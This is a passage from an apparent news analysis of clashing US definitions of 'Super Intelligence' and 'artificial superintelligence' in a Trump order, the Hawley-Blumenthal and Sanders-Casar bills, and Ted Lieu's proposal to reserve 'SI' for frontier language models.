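A court would probably not be confused, because a judge applies the definition in the statute and not the one in a press release. Confusion is more likely outside court. If the ban passed while Trump's order was still in force, an official might have to announce that the government was prosecuting one company for building artificial superintelligence and buying Super Intelligence from another. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines "artificial intelligence" in nearly the same words that the order relies on for "Super Intelligence", so in government usage artificial superintelligence would be a rare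 kind of Super Intelligence.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. Both lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, which also gives them a chance to fix the definitions. Sanders and Casar wanted their ban to be a priority if Democrats won both chambers, which they did. But the Democratic majorities are short of the two thirds needed to override a veto, and Trump has promised not to rein in the technology.

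Under Ted Lieu's plan, Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier language models that have reached superintelligence or are close to it. This would resolve part of the clash by restoring the distinction between a spam filter and a machine that outperforms the best people. It would also stop legislators from treating every system as an example of what some of them want to ban.

Lieu was describing how members of Congress should talk, and one representative can't bind the rest. A bill containing his rule would need to define "close to" and specify the domains, the group of people to compare the model with, and who would judge the result.
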